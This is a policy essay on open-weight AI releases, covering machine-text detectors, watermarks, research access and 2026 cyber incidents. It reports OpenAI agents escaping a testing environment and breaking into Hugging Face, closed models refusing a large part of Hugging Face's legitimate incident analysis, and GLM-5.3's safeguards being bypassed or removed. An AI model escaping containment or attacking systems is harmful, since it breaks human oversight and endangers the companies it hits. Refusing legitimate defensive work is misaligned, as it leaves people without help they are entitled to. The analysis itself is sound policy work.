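The 92% figure is due in large part to size, since the largest Grover was more than four times as big as any rival in the test. Among mid-sized detectors, Grover beat GPT-2 by about 9 percentage points, and among small ones by about 4. Grover had also trained only on news, while GPT-2 had trained on all kinds of web pages. Using the generator as the detector helped, but by less than the 92% figure suggests.

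Zellers and his colleagues had a plausible explanation for the advantage. A language model learns from human writing, but when it generates text, each word depends on words it has already chosen, so small oddities accumulate and a long text drifts away from how people write. Developers limit the drift by restricting the model to its more likely words, such as those that together account for 96% of the probability. But the text then lacks the unlikely words that people sometimes use, which also distinguishes it from human writing. If each word a person writes has a 4% chance of falling outside the permitted set, the chance that a 100-word passage contains no such word is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%, and for 500 words it is about one in 700 million. A long article with no unlikely words is therefore almost certainly machine-written. But models assign different probabilities to the same words, so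 a detector can best identify this difference when its probabilities match the generator's.

"Defending Against Neural Fake News" concluded that releasing generators was "critical", because defenders would otherwise have little recourse. However, in the paper's own tests, Grover, trained only to spot its own articles, also recognised articles by the full GPT-2 with 96% accuracy. A defender seems to have needed a good generator, but not necessarily the attacker's.

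The team didn't give its largest model to everyone at first, either. Rowan Zellers explained in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that they had published the smaller versions and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams that applied for it. He rejected letting researchers query the model without seeing its weights, because he thought this would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder research on defences. But he found checking every applicant slow, and was uncomfortable that his team had made up the rules on its own. Vetted sharing had already served the defenders who applied by the time the team published the largest model in full, several months later. The team did so partly because of the replaceability argument, since others had by then released large models of their own.

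### OpenAI's detector

OpenAI gave the same reason as the Grover team when it published the full GPT-2 that November, saying it was releasing the weights "to facilitate detection" of the model's output. It also released a detector, which identified GPT-2's text with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI had built the detector from RoBERTa, a model that reads in both directions, as BERT does, and isn't designed to generate text. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, RoBERTa consistently beat GPT-2 models of the same size at detection, a result "in part contrary" to Grover's.

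Training such a detector requires a large supply of the generator's text, but not its weights. OpenAI had published sample outputs from all four sizes of GPT-2 in May, six months before it released the largest. Having the weights lets defenders produce new samples under other conditions, which was useful because detectors could fail when the conditions changed. Some detectors trained on text produced with one setting for choosing words did little better than chance on text produced with another. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier, simpler detector fell to 76%.

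Even at 95% accuracy, most of the articles a detector flags will be human-written if machine-written articles are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website are machine-written, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It will flag 95 of the machine-written articles but also 495 human-written ones, so more than four in five of the flagged articles will be human-written. With 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten. OpenAI had estimated in August 2019 that a system in real use would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and with information about how the text was posted, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

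### Detection without the weights

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI launched a new detector for text from many different models, including its own. No one had better access to OpenAI's models than the company itself, but *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reported that the tool identified only 26% of the AI-written passages in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

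Around the same time, researchers at Stanford tried a method called DetectGPT, which relies on the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text. Stanford HAI's *Human Writer or AI?* reports that it recognised machine-written text 95% of the time using GPT-NeoX, an open model. It also worked, with slightly less confidence, when a different model had written the text, so little remains of the 2019 argument beyond a slight advantage from having the model that wrote it.

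Detectors have since become very good at recognising text from closed models, even though the detectors' makers never had those models' weights. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago study, tested text from four closed models and found that one commercial detector, Pangram, made essentially no errors on passages of medium length or longer. When Epoch AI tested the detectors available in June 2026, neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero mistook for AI writing any of 495 passages by people who had published work before ChatGPT. Of 297 passages that newer closed models had written from a simple prompt, Pangram missed none and GPTZero missed two.

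By late 2026, general-purpose models could detect AI-written text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram, and mistook one of 9,687 human texts for AI writing. Open-weight models did worse. On a smaller sample that included AI-edited human writing, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83%, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

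The same study asked models to name the laboratory behind a text. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the laboratory for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are closed. No model was right more than 35% of the time about texts from eight other laboratories. The models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's, even though K3's weights are public. Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the reason.

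These detectors do much worse when someone tries to fool them. When Epoch AI showed models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors caught less than 4% of AI text reworked by a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI writing. They also flagged many human abstracts that an AI had lightly edited (64% to 80% for Pangram). *Commercial AI Text Detectors Lack Robustness for High-Stakes Environments* (2026), from FICS Research at the University of Florida, reports that a simple change to the generating model made commercial detectors basically useless.

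These results are compatible with the high scores above, because most of the texts behind those scores were undisguised. Defenders no longer need the generator's weights to detect ordinary machine-written text. The weights would probably help a little with disguised text, because defenders could practise detecting the output of fine-tuned versions. They would help less if a person or another program had rewritten the text, because the final wording would no longer be the model's.

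### Watermarks work only while the developer is in control

A developer can also make detection easier by marking the text as the model writes it. The best-known method comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before choosing each word, a language model gives a score to every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every token, which is often part of a word). The watermarking software uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, with a different division each time. It adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the green words, then picks a word as usual.

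The bonus matters mainly where more than one word would fit. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green word's odds by e², or about 7.4. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, the chance of choosing the green one rises from 50% to 88%. If a red word has a probability of 99.9%, the chance of a green word rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%, so the text still makes sense.

Someone checking a text needs to know the rule but doesn't need to run the model. They just count the green words. If each list contains half the vocabulary, about 100 words of an ordinary 200-word passage will be green. The odds of 140 being green by chance are less than one in ten million.

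This reverses the logic of 2019, since the defender doesn't need the weights but the developer must keep them private. Software separate from the weights adds the bonus after the model has scored the words, so anyone running a downloaded model can leave that software out. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that this is why the watermarks companies already use on closed models don't carry over to open ones.

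Developers can instead try to train a model so that its weights favour certain words. The mark then has to survive later changes to the model. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the existing methods against common modifications, including fine-tuning, merging two models, and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). They found that none of the methods was durable. People routinely make these changes without meaning to remove the mark.

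To test whether watermarks survive deliberate removal, *OpenStamp* (2026) fine-tuned a watermarked model on up to 60 million tokens of web text from the collection that Gokaslan and Cohen had made for their copy of GPT-2. *OpenStamp* also mentions earlier evidence that, after ordinary fine-tuning, a watermark can remain strong in general text but weaken in the model's answers to instructions, which are what most people use a model for.

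In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by Z.ai and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that people can run open-weight models without any labelling software and can strip out marks built into the weights. Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* reports that a voluntary European code now guides developers on marking text where technically feasible. A company like Z.ai can mark what its own service produces, but it cannot make people who download its models do the same. This also limits what a watermark on Claude or Gemini can achieve. The watermark shows where a text came from, but a text without one could still be AI-generated, because the writer may have used an open model.

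### From recognising text to studying the model

After 2023 the argument about access became much broader. Defenders of open weights now say that outsiders need the weights to check developers' claims, look for hidden flaws, and study how models work and how to make them safer. Some of these arguments are older. In *OpenAI*, a 2019 article in The Gradient, the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang asked OpenAI to publish GPT-2, partly so that others could replicate its results. He trusted OpenAI's account of GPT-2, but he warned that other developers would lie and that nobody could catch them without a way to verify their claims.

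One kind of access discussed in this debate is through an interface, which lets people send a model prompts and read its answers. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argued for arrangements of this kind as an alternative to publishing a model. The developer keeps the model and decides how others may interact with it.

*Beyond Release* (2025), by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, points out that when researchers use a model through an interface, the developer may change it without notice, and filters around it can give a false impression of how the model itself behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues for giving auditors more access. With the weights and the model's internal calculations, an auditor can search for harmful behaviour more efficiently, fine-tune the model to reveal abilities that don't normally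 show, and study what happens inside it. The paper says developers can provide this access without publishing the weights, by letting approved auditors work on secure machines and under contract.

Researchers don't need approval to study a model whose weights are published, but running a large one is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that a researcher would need twelve high-end Nvidia chips, costing about $300,000 in total, to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at its original precision. By the same method, Kimi K3, stored at one byte per weight, would need about 24 newer chips costing roughly $770,000 in total. Researchers can rent chips by the hour, but those without a large budget may learn more about a model this size by using it through a cheap interface than by downloading its weights for free.

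### Which research needs public weights

Much research on how models behave requires only an interface. Desai and colleagues compared 72 models by giving them the same prompt, and Epoch AI needed only the text produced by the three closed models it studied. The main weakness of such studies is that others may be unable to repeat them. Anyone testing Fable 5 in June 2026 lost access to it for nearly nineteen days, and when a company retires a model, nobody outside the company can check an old result. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as someone keeps the files.

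Testing a model's most dangerous abilities requires more than the public interface, because safeguards interfere with the tests. The British and American institutes tested closed models with the safeguards switched off, which required the developers to cooperate but not to publish the models. Amodei's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees would go further. Under such arrangements, though, the company still chooses the evaluators and may leave out its harshest critics.

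Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, generally can't be done through an ordinary interface. Tse and colleagues say the same of some work on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Supervised access would in principle be enough for both, but most researchers don't have it. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as a release that allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Those researchers didn't have to persuade a company that their projects were worthwhile.

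Public weights are not enough for some safety research. One promising safeguard for open models is to remove dangerous material, such as texts relevant to biological weapons, from the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of such weapons, and that in one project the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Another team found that a version of this method didn't work on gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. To find out, a researcher would need training data, details of the method, and enough computing power to train models with and without the dangerous material.

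Very few research questions require that everyone can download a model. Perhaps the clearest example is the question of how strangers will modify it. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and researchers can study these modifications only because developers released the original models. But this research examines a consequence of openness, so it would be odd to count it as a reason for more openness.

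The better case for public weights is that they let many people start research without permission, including people no developer would have approved, and let others repeat that research years later. The research value of another release, like its marginal risk, depends on which models are already public. As of late 2026, someone studying how models like R1 reason can already choose among several, and would gain less from another unless it behaved in a new way. New behaviour is most likely in the most capable models, which are also the riskiest to publish.

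### Do open weights make safeguards easier to develop?

The open letter of July 2026 gave safety as one reason for supporting open weights. Nvidia and the other signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open models let many researchers find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They compared this to open-source software, where transparency can be more secure than secrecy.

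Amodei replied in his statement for Anthropic that open weights don't "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, and that the opposite was at least as likely. The signatories had stated flatly that open weights let a broad community develop safeguards, but wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety as a whole. Amodei didn't explain how open weights could make safeguards harder to develop. His detailed example was about a separate question, whether defenders could keep up with biological attacks. He did say that safeguards are very difficult to apply to open-weight models, which is a good objection to the comparison with software.

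A volunteer who finds a flaw in an open-source program can usually correct it and send the correction to everyone, but an outsider who finds that K3 will help with a cyberattack has no faulty line of code to correct. She may be able to train a safer version, but Moonshot can't make anyone use it. Tse and colleagues accept that updates to open-weight models help only if users choose to adopt them, and criminals have good reason to keep the old version.

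Open weights therefore help people discover problems in a model much more than they help anyone fix those problems in that model. The discoveries can still be useful for other models. If researchers use an open model to learn how to detect deception from a model's internal calculations, the developer of a closed model can build the method into its service and run it for every user, so closed developers may gain more safety from open research than open developers do.

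Research by a developer that keeps its own best models closed can also help make open ones safer. Amodei mentioned work by Anthropic and AE Studio, a technology company, on training models in separable parts, which he thought might make open-weight models safer.

Amodei wants tests before release to settle whether open models pose more risk and whether safeguards can reduce it. Such tests could show that a model is too dangerous to publish, but they can't measure what outside researchers would learn from it over the following year. Whoever sets the rules will have to estimate that benefit another way, for example by counting how many of the safeguards now used on closed models were first developed by outsiders on open ones.

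## Broad access as a defence against misuse

Research on published models protects people slowly and indirectly. OpenAI's founders had a more immediate defence in mind when they promised to share their work. They thought that if almost everyone had powerful AI, the people who wanted to stop an attack would have enough of it to succeed.

### Altman's answer about Dr. Evil

In the December 2015 interview that Alexander quoted on Slate Star Codex, Steven Levy asked the founders, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman said that most people are good and "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements", and he expected many AIs to contain the occasional bad actor in the same way.

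Broad access works as a defence only if people who want to prevent harm outnumber those who want to cause it, have AI about as good as the attackers', and can defend at least as fast as the attackers can attack. The first condition is surely met, but it helps less than Altman implied. Large numbers are useful when defenders can share their work. If a volunteer repairs a flaw in Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, everyone who installs the update is safer. But if a criminal phones a pensioner using an AI imitation of her grandson's voice, millions of honest people with the same software can't do much to protect her.

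Having many well-meaning users also doesn't help when a single failure can be catastrophic. Alexander opened his post with a story about well-meaning people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons. They work out how to build a bomb from parts of a Model T engine and send instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong destroys half the planet, and within a week both halves are gone. Alexander was warning about carelessness, but the story also applies to one malicious household among millions of peaceful ones.

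Altman compared a world where everyone has powerful AI with a world where one person does. He left out the possibility that a few hundred vetted organisations have it, which is roughly what some closed developers tried in 2026.

### What Zhang would have withheld

Hugh Zhang, who asked OpenAI in The Gradient to publish GPT-2, was more careful than Altman about when openness protects people. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He thought society had to restrict access to the most dangerous destructive technologies, including the knowledge of how to make them, because knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't save anyone from fallout. He added that it isn't enough for one researcher to keep quiet, because somebody else will repeat the discovery within years or even months unless an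 outside force stops the research.

Zhang argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Stalin had his enemies executed and then erased from photographs, which worked partly because few people realised photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave far better tools to high school students, and society survived because everyone had heard of Photoshop. Zhang expected people to become similarly sceptical of machine-made text, speech and video.

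He classed GPT-2 as a deceptive technology but thought it was too weak to be of direct use to a propagandist. In the story OpenAI chose to showcase the model, about a herd of English-speaking unicorns, the animals apparently have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. He thought a published model would teach the public more about the technology than a blog read by specialists would. He would have accepted a short delay between the paper and the code for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, and he advised OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one.

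Zhang's distinction is useful, but awareness is a weaker defence than he suggested. People who know that software can imitate voices must still decide whether to believe the next phone call, and if they become suspicious of everything, they will also reject true reports. His two classes also leave out hacking. A break-in works whatever the victim believes, so publicity alone won't stop it, but people can repair the weaknesses that hackers exploit, whereas they have no similar defence against nuclear weapons. Zhang could ignore hacking in 2019 because, apart from autonomous weapons, most fears about the misuse of AI concerned deception, but by 2026 most of the dispute over open weights was about hacking.

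### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The Oxford researchers Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) gave the question its most systematic early treatment in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They noticed that both sides in the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", after the practice of telling a software company about a flaw privately before telling the public. Gokaslan, who had helped copy GPT-2, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before going public. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason to publish, as in computer security.

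Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to work out who would gain from a publication. For attackers, they mainly asked whether the attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the work but not to have produced it themselves. Who is in that zone depends on what the developer publishes. A paper mostly helps experts who had almost reached the same idea, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and weights help people who couldn't afford the training.

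They deliberately excluded the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing. If every research group reasoned that way, they would all publish. They thought researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

The same two questions apply to defenders, who may already know the information or be unable to use it. But someone also has to look for a solution, a solution has to exist, and it has to reach everyone who needs it at an affordable cost. Software flaws largely meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Nuclear weapons are the hardest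 case, since the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the locks more than the software, because AI can imitate people and so exploits the ways people deal with one another. They gave the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The "flaw" here is that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody would want to patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it might have to monitor calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices. Attackers can also practise against a detector. When the Grover team removed the fake articles that its detector caught, the detector was worse at recognising the rest until it had trained on many of them.

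They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security and acknowledged that the other benefits of publishing could outweigh the harm.

Applied to the three dangers that people have discussed most, the framework gives roughly these answers:

| Danger | Could attackers manage without the publication? | Is there a good defence? | How fast can it spread? |
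|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written propaganda | Some governments could, most smaller groups couldn't | Only a partial one | Slowly, as people change their habits |
| A flaw in software | Often | Yes, a patch | Within days or weeks, if users install it |
| An engineered virus | Very few could | Sometimes, though HIV still has no vaccine | Slowly, through testing, factories and clinics |

The encouraging answer about software applies to news of a single flaw, and releasing an AI model that finds flaws is different. A researcher who reports a flaw responsibly tells the software company exactly what to repair before attackers find out. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can find thousands of flaws, everyone gets the model on the same day and nobody has a list of what to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about borrowing from computer security therefore applies even to AI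 models used within that field.

Earlier hacking tools are a closer comparison. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI describes similar fears in the 2000s, when easy-to-use programs such as Metasploit became widely available. Attackers adopted them, but serious defenders also used them to test their own systems. According to the commentary, the danger is greatest before defenders adapt.

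### The return of the argument in 2026

Nvidia and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter revived Altman's 2015 argument, but only for cyberattacks. They wrote that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They also expected many teams to find and repair flaws. Like Altman, they assumed that defenders would have equal tools and act quickly, and they reached the same conclusion. Altman's company signed the letter a few days later.

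This defence depends on defenders and attackers having comparable models. Suppose that a hospital's network has 50 weaknesses and that the hospital repairs the 45 its model finds. An attacker whose copy of the model misses the same five finds nothing, but an attacker with a better model, which finds 49 of the original 50, still has at least four ways in. Even equal models aren't always enough. If the model misses a random tenth of the weaknesses on each run, the attacker's run will almost certainly find at least one of the five that the hospital's run missed, so the hospital would need to run it repeatedly.

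This is a good reason to give defenders the best models available, but not by itself a reason to give them to everyone, because closed developers could supply the hospital too. The signatories needed some evidence that closed developers would not, and an incident earlier that month had provided it.

### Hugging Face and the models that refused

On 16 July, eight days before the letter, Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. An AI system that sorts security alerts helped staff notice the intrusion. They then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

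Hugging Face's staff first tried leading closed models through their commercial interfaces. To analyse the log, they had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and completed in hours an analysis that Hugging Face says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on the company's systems.

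Fortune (2026) reported that the company later named the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The attackers turned out to be OpenAI agents that had escaped from their testing environment. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability. It also confirmed that Hugging Face had begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models before the two companies made contact.

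In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, called the incident "a clear example of why open models actually make cyber defense easier" (Ng, 2026). Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, although its business is hosting open models and it later signed the letter. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and said that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models.

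The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct a legitimate defender at a critical moment, but not that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, by AISI's measure, and one of the attacking models was a prototype more capable than anything OpenAI sold. Reading a long log quickly is easier than breaking into a well-run company. The incident is also hard to count as a case of open weights protecting people from a danger that closed development had avoided, or the reverse, because the attacker was a closed model with its safeguards turned down.

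Closed developers can partly solve the problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it brought Hugging Face into after the breach. But a company that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for approval, and some companies will never want to send stolen passwords to an outside supplier. Open weights need no approval and can run on a company's own machines, but their developer can't limit the help to defenders. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software, and criminals could take advantage of this as easily as Hugging Face could.

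### Amodei's objection from biology

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei disputed the letter's claim about defenders, using biology as his main example. He worried that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He wrote that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

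If every laboratory had the same model, scientists might design a vaccine sooner. They would still have to test it, and others would have to manufacture it and give it to hundreds of millions of people. An attacker has none of this work to do. Altman could therefore be right in his assumption about equal tools and still be badly wrong about speed.

Amodei's argument is strong here, and some early supporters of openness would have agreed with him. Zhang listed engineered viruses among the technologies that nobody should make easily accessible, and Shevlane and Dafoe used viruses to show why publication sometimes has little defensive value. The signatories of the 2026 letter didn't mention biology. They asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable for most software, where people can learn from early attacks. It would be a terrible policy for pandemics if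 "demonstrated" meant that somebody had already caused one, though a laboratory test might also count.

The pre-release tests Amodei wants can show how much a model would help an attacker. Judging the other half of his claim, that defence would be too slow, requires evidence about factories and public health, which people can collect without testing any model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already tried a different way of giving defenders comparable tools. Its Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave partners early access to the model Mythos Preview. This is close to responsible disclosure, except that those who can fix flaws get a whole model early instead of a report on one flaw.

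Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. After a flaw is found, the software company still has to write and test a patch, and its customers have to install it.

Glasswing works best for software that many people use. When a partner finds a flaw in a popular browser, one patch protects hundreds of millions of people outside the programme. Glasswing does much less for a company that has left a password in a public file or forgotten to protect a server. Partners are unlikely to look for such mistakes, and the company probably isn't a partner itself.

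Anthropic always meant the restriction to be temporary. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a 'Safe' Version* (2026) quotes an update from early June in which the company said it was working to release models this capable to everyone. It said this would first require very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. Days later it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. The same month, Uren (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot, because nobody could now restrict such abilities to well-meaning people.

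### GLM-5.3 and the end of the head start

Glasswing's partners had less than five months before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai published them on 25 August after holding them back for about two weeks. Anthropic's report followed on 29 September, and Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's main results. On ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. In a second test, on 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had never done so.

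Anthropic also had a researcher use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a copy of a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is probably the most worrying result in the report, because the benchmark used known flaws.

Z.ai's and Anthropic's safeguards differed far more than their models' abilities. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk adds that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI's own assessment, published twelve days earlier, also ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at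 hacking.

Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, but accepted that defenders could benefit too. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own computer, was uncomfortable with the result. He likes such models because nobody can take them away or quietly change them, but that is also true of a copy downloaded by a criminal.

Lambert was less alarmed. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), he could point to no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by 6 October, six weeks after its release, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, particularly if the attacker ran it on their own machines, so one would expect no public attributions even if there had been quite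 a few attacks.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors were reporting break-ins by people using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the steps of an attack. The best known, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

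Programmers originally designed these frameworks for defenders, who stage attacks on their own organisations to find weak points. This illustrates what Shevlane and Dafoe called transferability, where one side can adapt knowledge intended for the other. It also complicates the signatories' point about simulating attacks, because a tool that simulates an attack well can usually carry one out.

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* explains that attackers were mostly doing familiar things more quickly, cheaply and persistently. Intruders can now find an exposed key within minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attackers' frameworks are also noisy and easy to detect, at least for now, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

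Three weeks earlier, the evidence had looked better for defenders. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

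The two reports are consistent if defenders are doing well on shared software and badly on everything else. One Linux patch protects everyone who installs it, but thousands of organisations must each find their own forgotten key. Altman's large population of good people can help fix shared software. Each organisation depends mostly on its own staff, who may be few and busy, to find its forgotten key.

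Even a skilled defender can't simply give an AI agent the job. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, David Chismon, a senior technical officer at the agency, quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker mainly needs an exploit that works, but a hospital may have to persuade doctors to stop using an infected server before shutting it down, and few managers would let an AI agent make that decision alone. Martin reports that Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough. This is the clearest evidence against Altman's third assumption, though it is a judgement about only the next few years.

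Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the rise is due to open weights. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models through their developers' interfaces, and the agency didn't say how much they contributed compared with open models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights a week before the rise began, which suggests a link, but the frameworks were spreading too. The agency also found that attackers mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, which suggests that many of them didn't need a model that good.

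In the incidents where investigators know which model was used, it was often a closed one. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In June the security research group OALABS Research examined files that an intruder had left on a server he was using to attack other companies. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* found that he had relied mostly on Anthropic's Claude Code and a little on OpenAI's Codex.

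A handful of known cases can't show which models most attackers use, and there is reason to expect these cases to be unrepresentative. Anthropic can search its own records for misuse, but it can't see what people do with other companies' models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models to avoid being watched. The NCSC had earlier forecast that most groups outside the top tier would adapt both commercial and open-source models, and that releasing capable open models would strengthen both attack and defence. To measure what share of attackers use each type, investigators would need to recover the attackers' own files, as OALABS did, in a large and fairly random sample of break-ins.

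## Release decisions as precedents

Much of the 2019 dispute over GPT-2 was about future models, because both sides expected other developers to follow OpenAI's example. OpenAI was unsure whether it was right to withhold GPT-2, and many critics were convinced it was wrong, but they also argued about the release practices the decision would encourage.

### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, but also because it wanted AI researchers to start discussing what they should publish, as biologists and computer security researchers had done for years. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment". It knew that other groups could build a copy, but hoped that few would at first, giving everyone else some time to think. It promised to return to the subject in six months, but didn't promise to release the full model.

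In May, OpenAI announced a plan to release GPT-2 in stages, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's position. OpenAI would publish a family of models one at a time, from small to large, and study their effects between releases. Meanwhile, it would share the larger versions privately with chosen partners.

| 2019 | Number of weights | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
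| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Large samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

When deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would publish something similar, how much demand there was for good uses, and whether anyone was misusing the smallest version. It thought that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full model, and that many others could already train one like it.

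By August, OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether GPT-2's writing fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether detectors still worked on fine-tuned versions. In one Cornell experiment, a person picked out the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would, and 72% of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version that month and said in the same post that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

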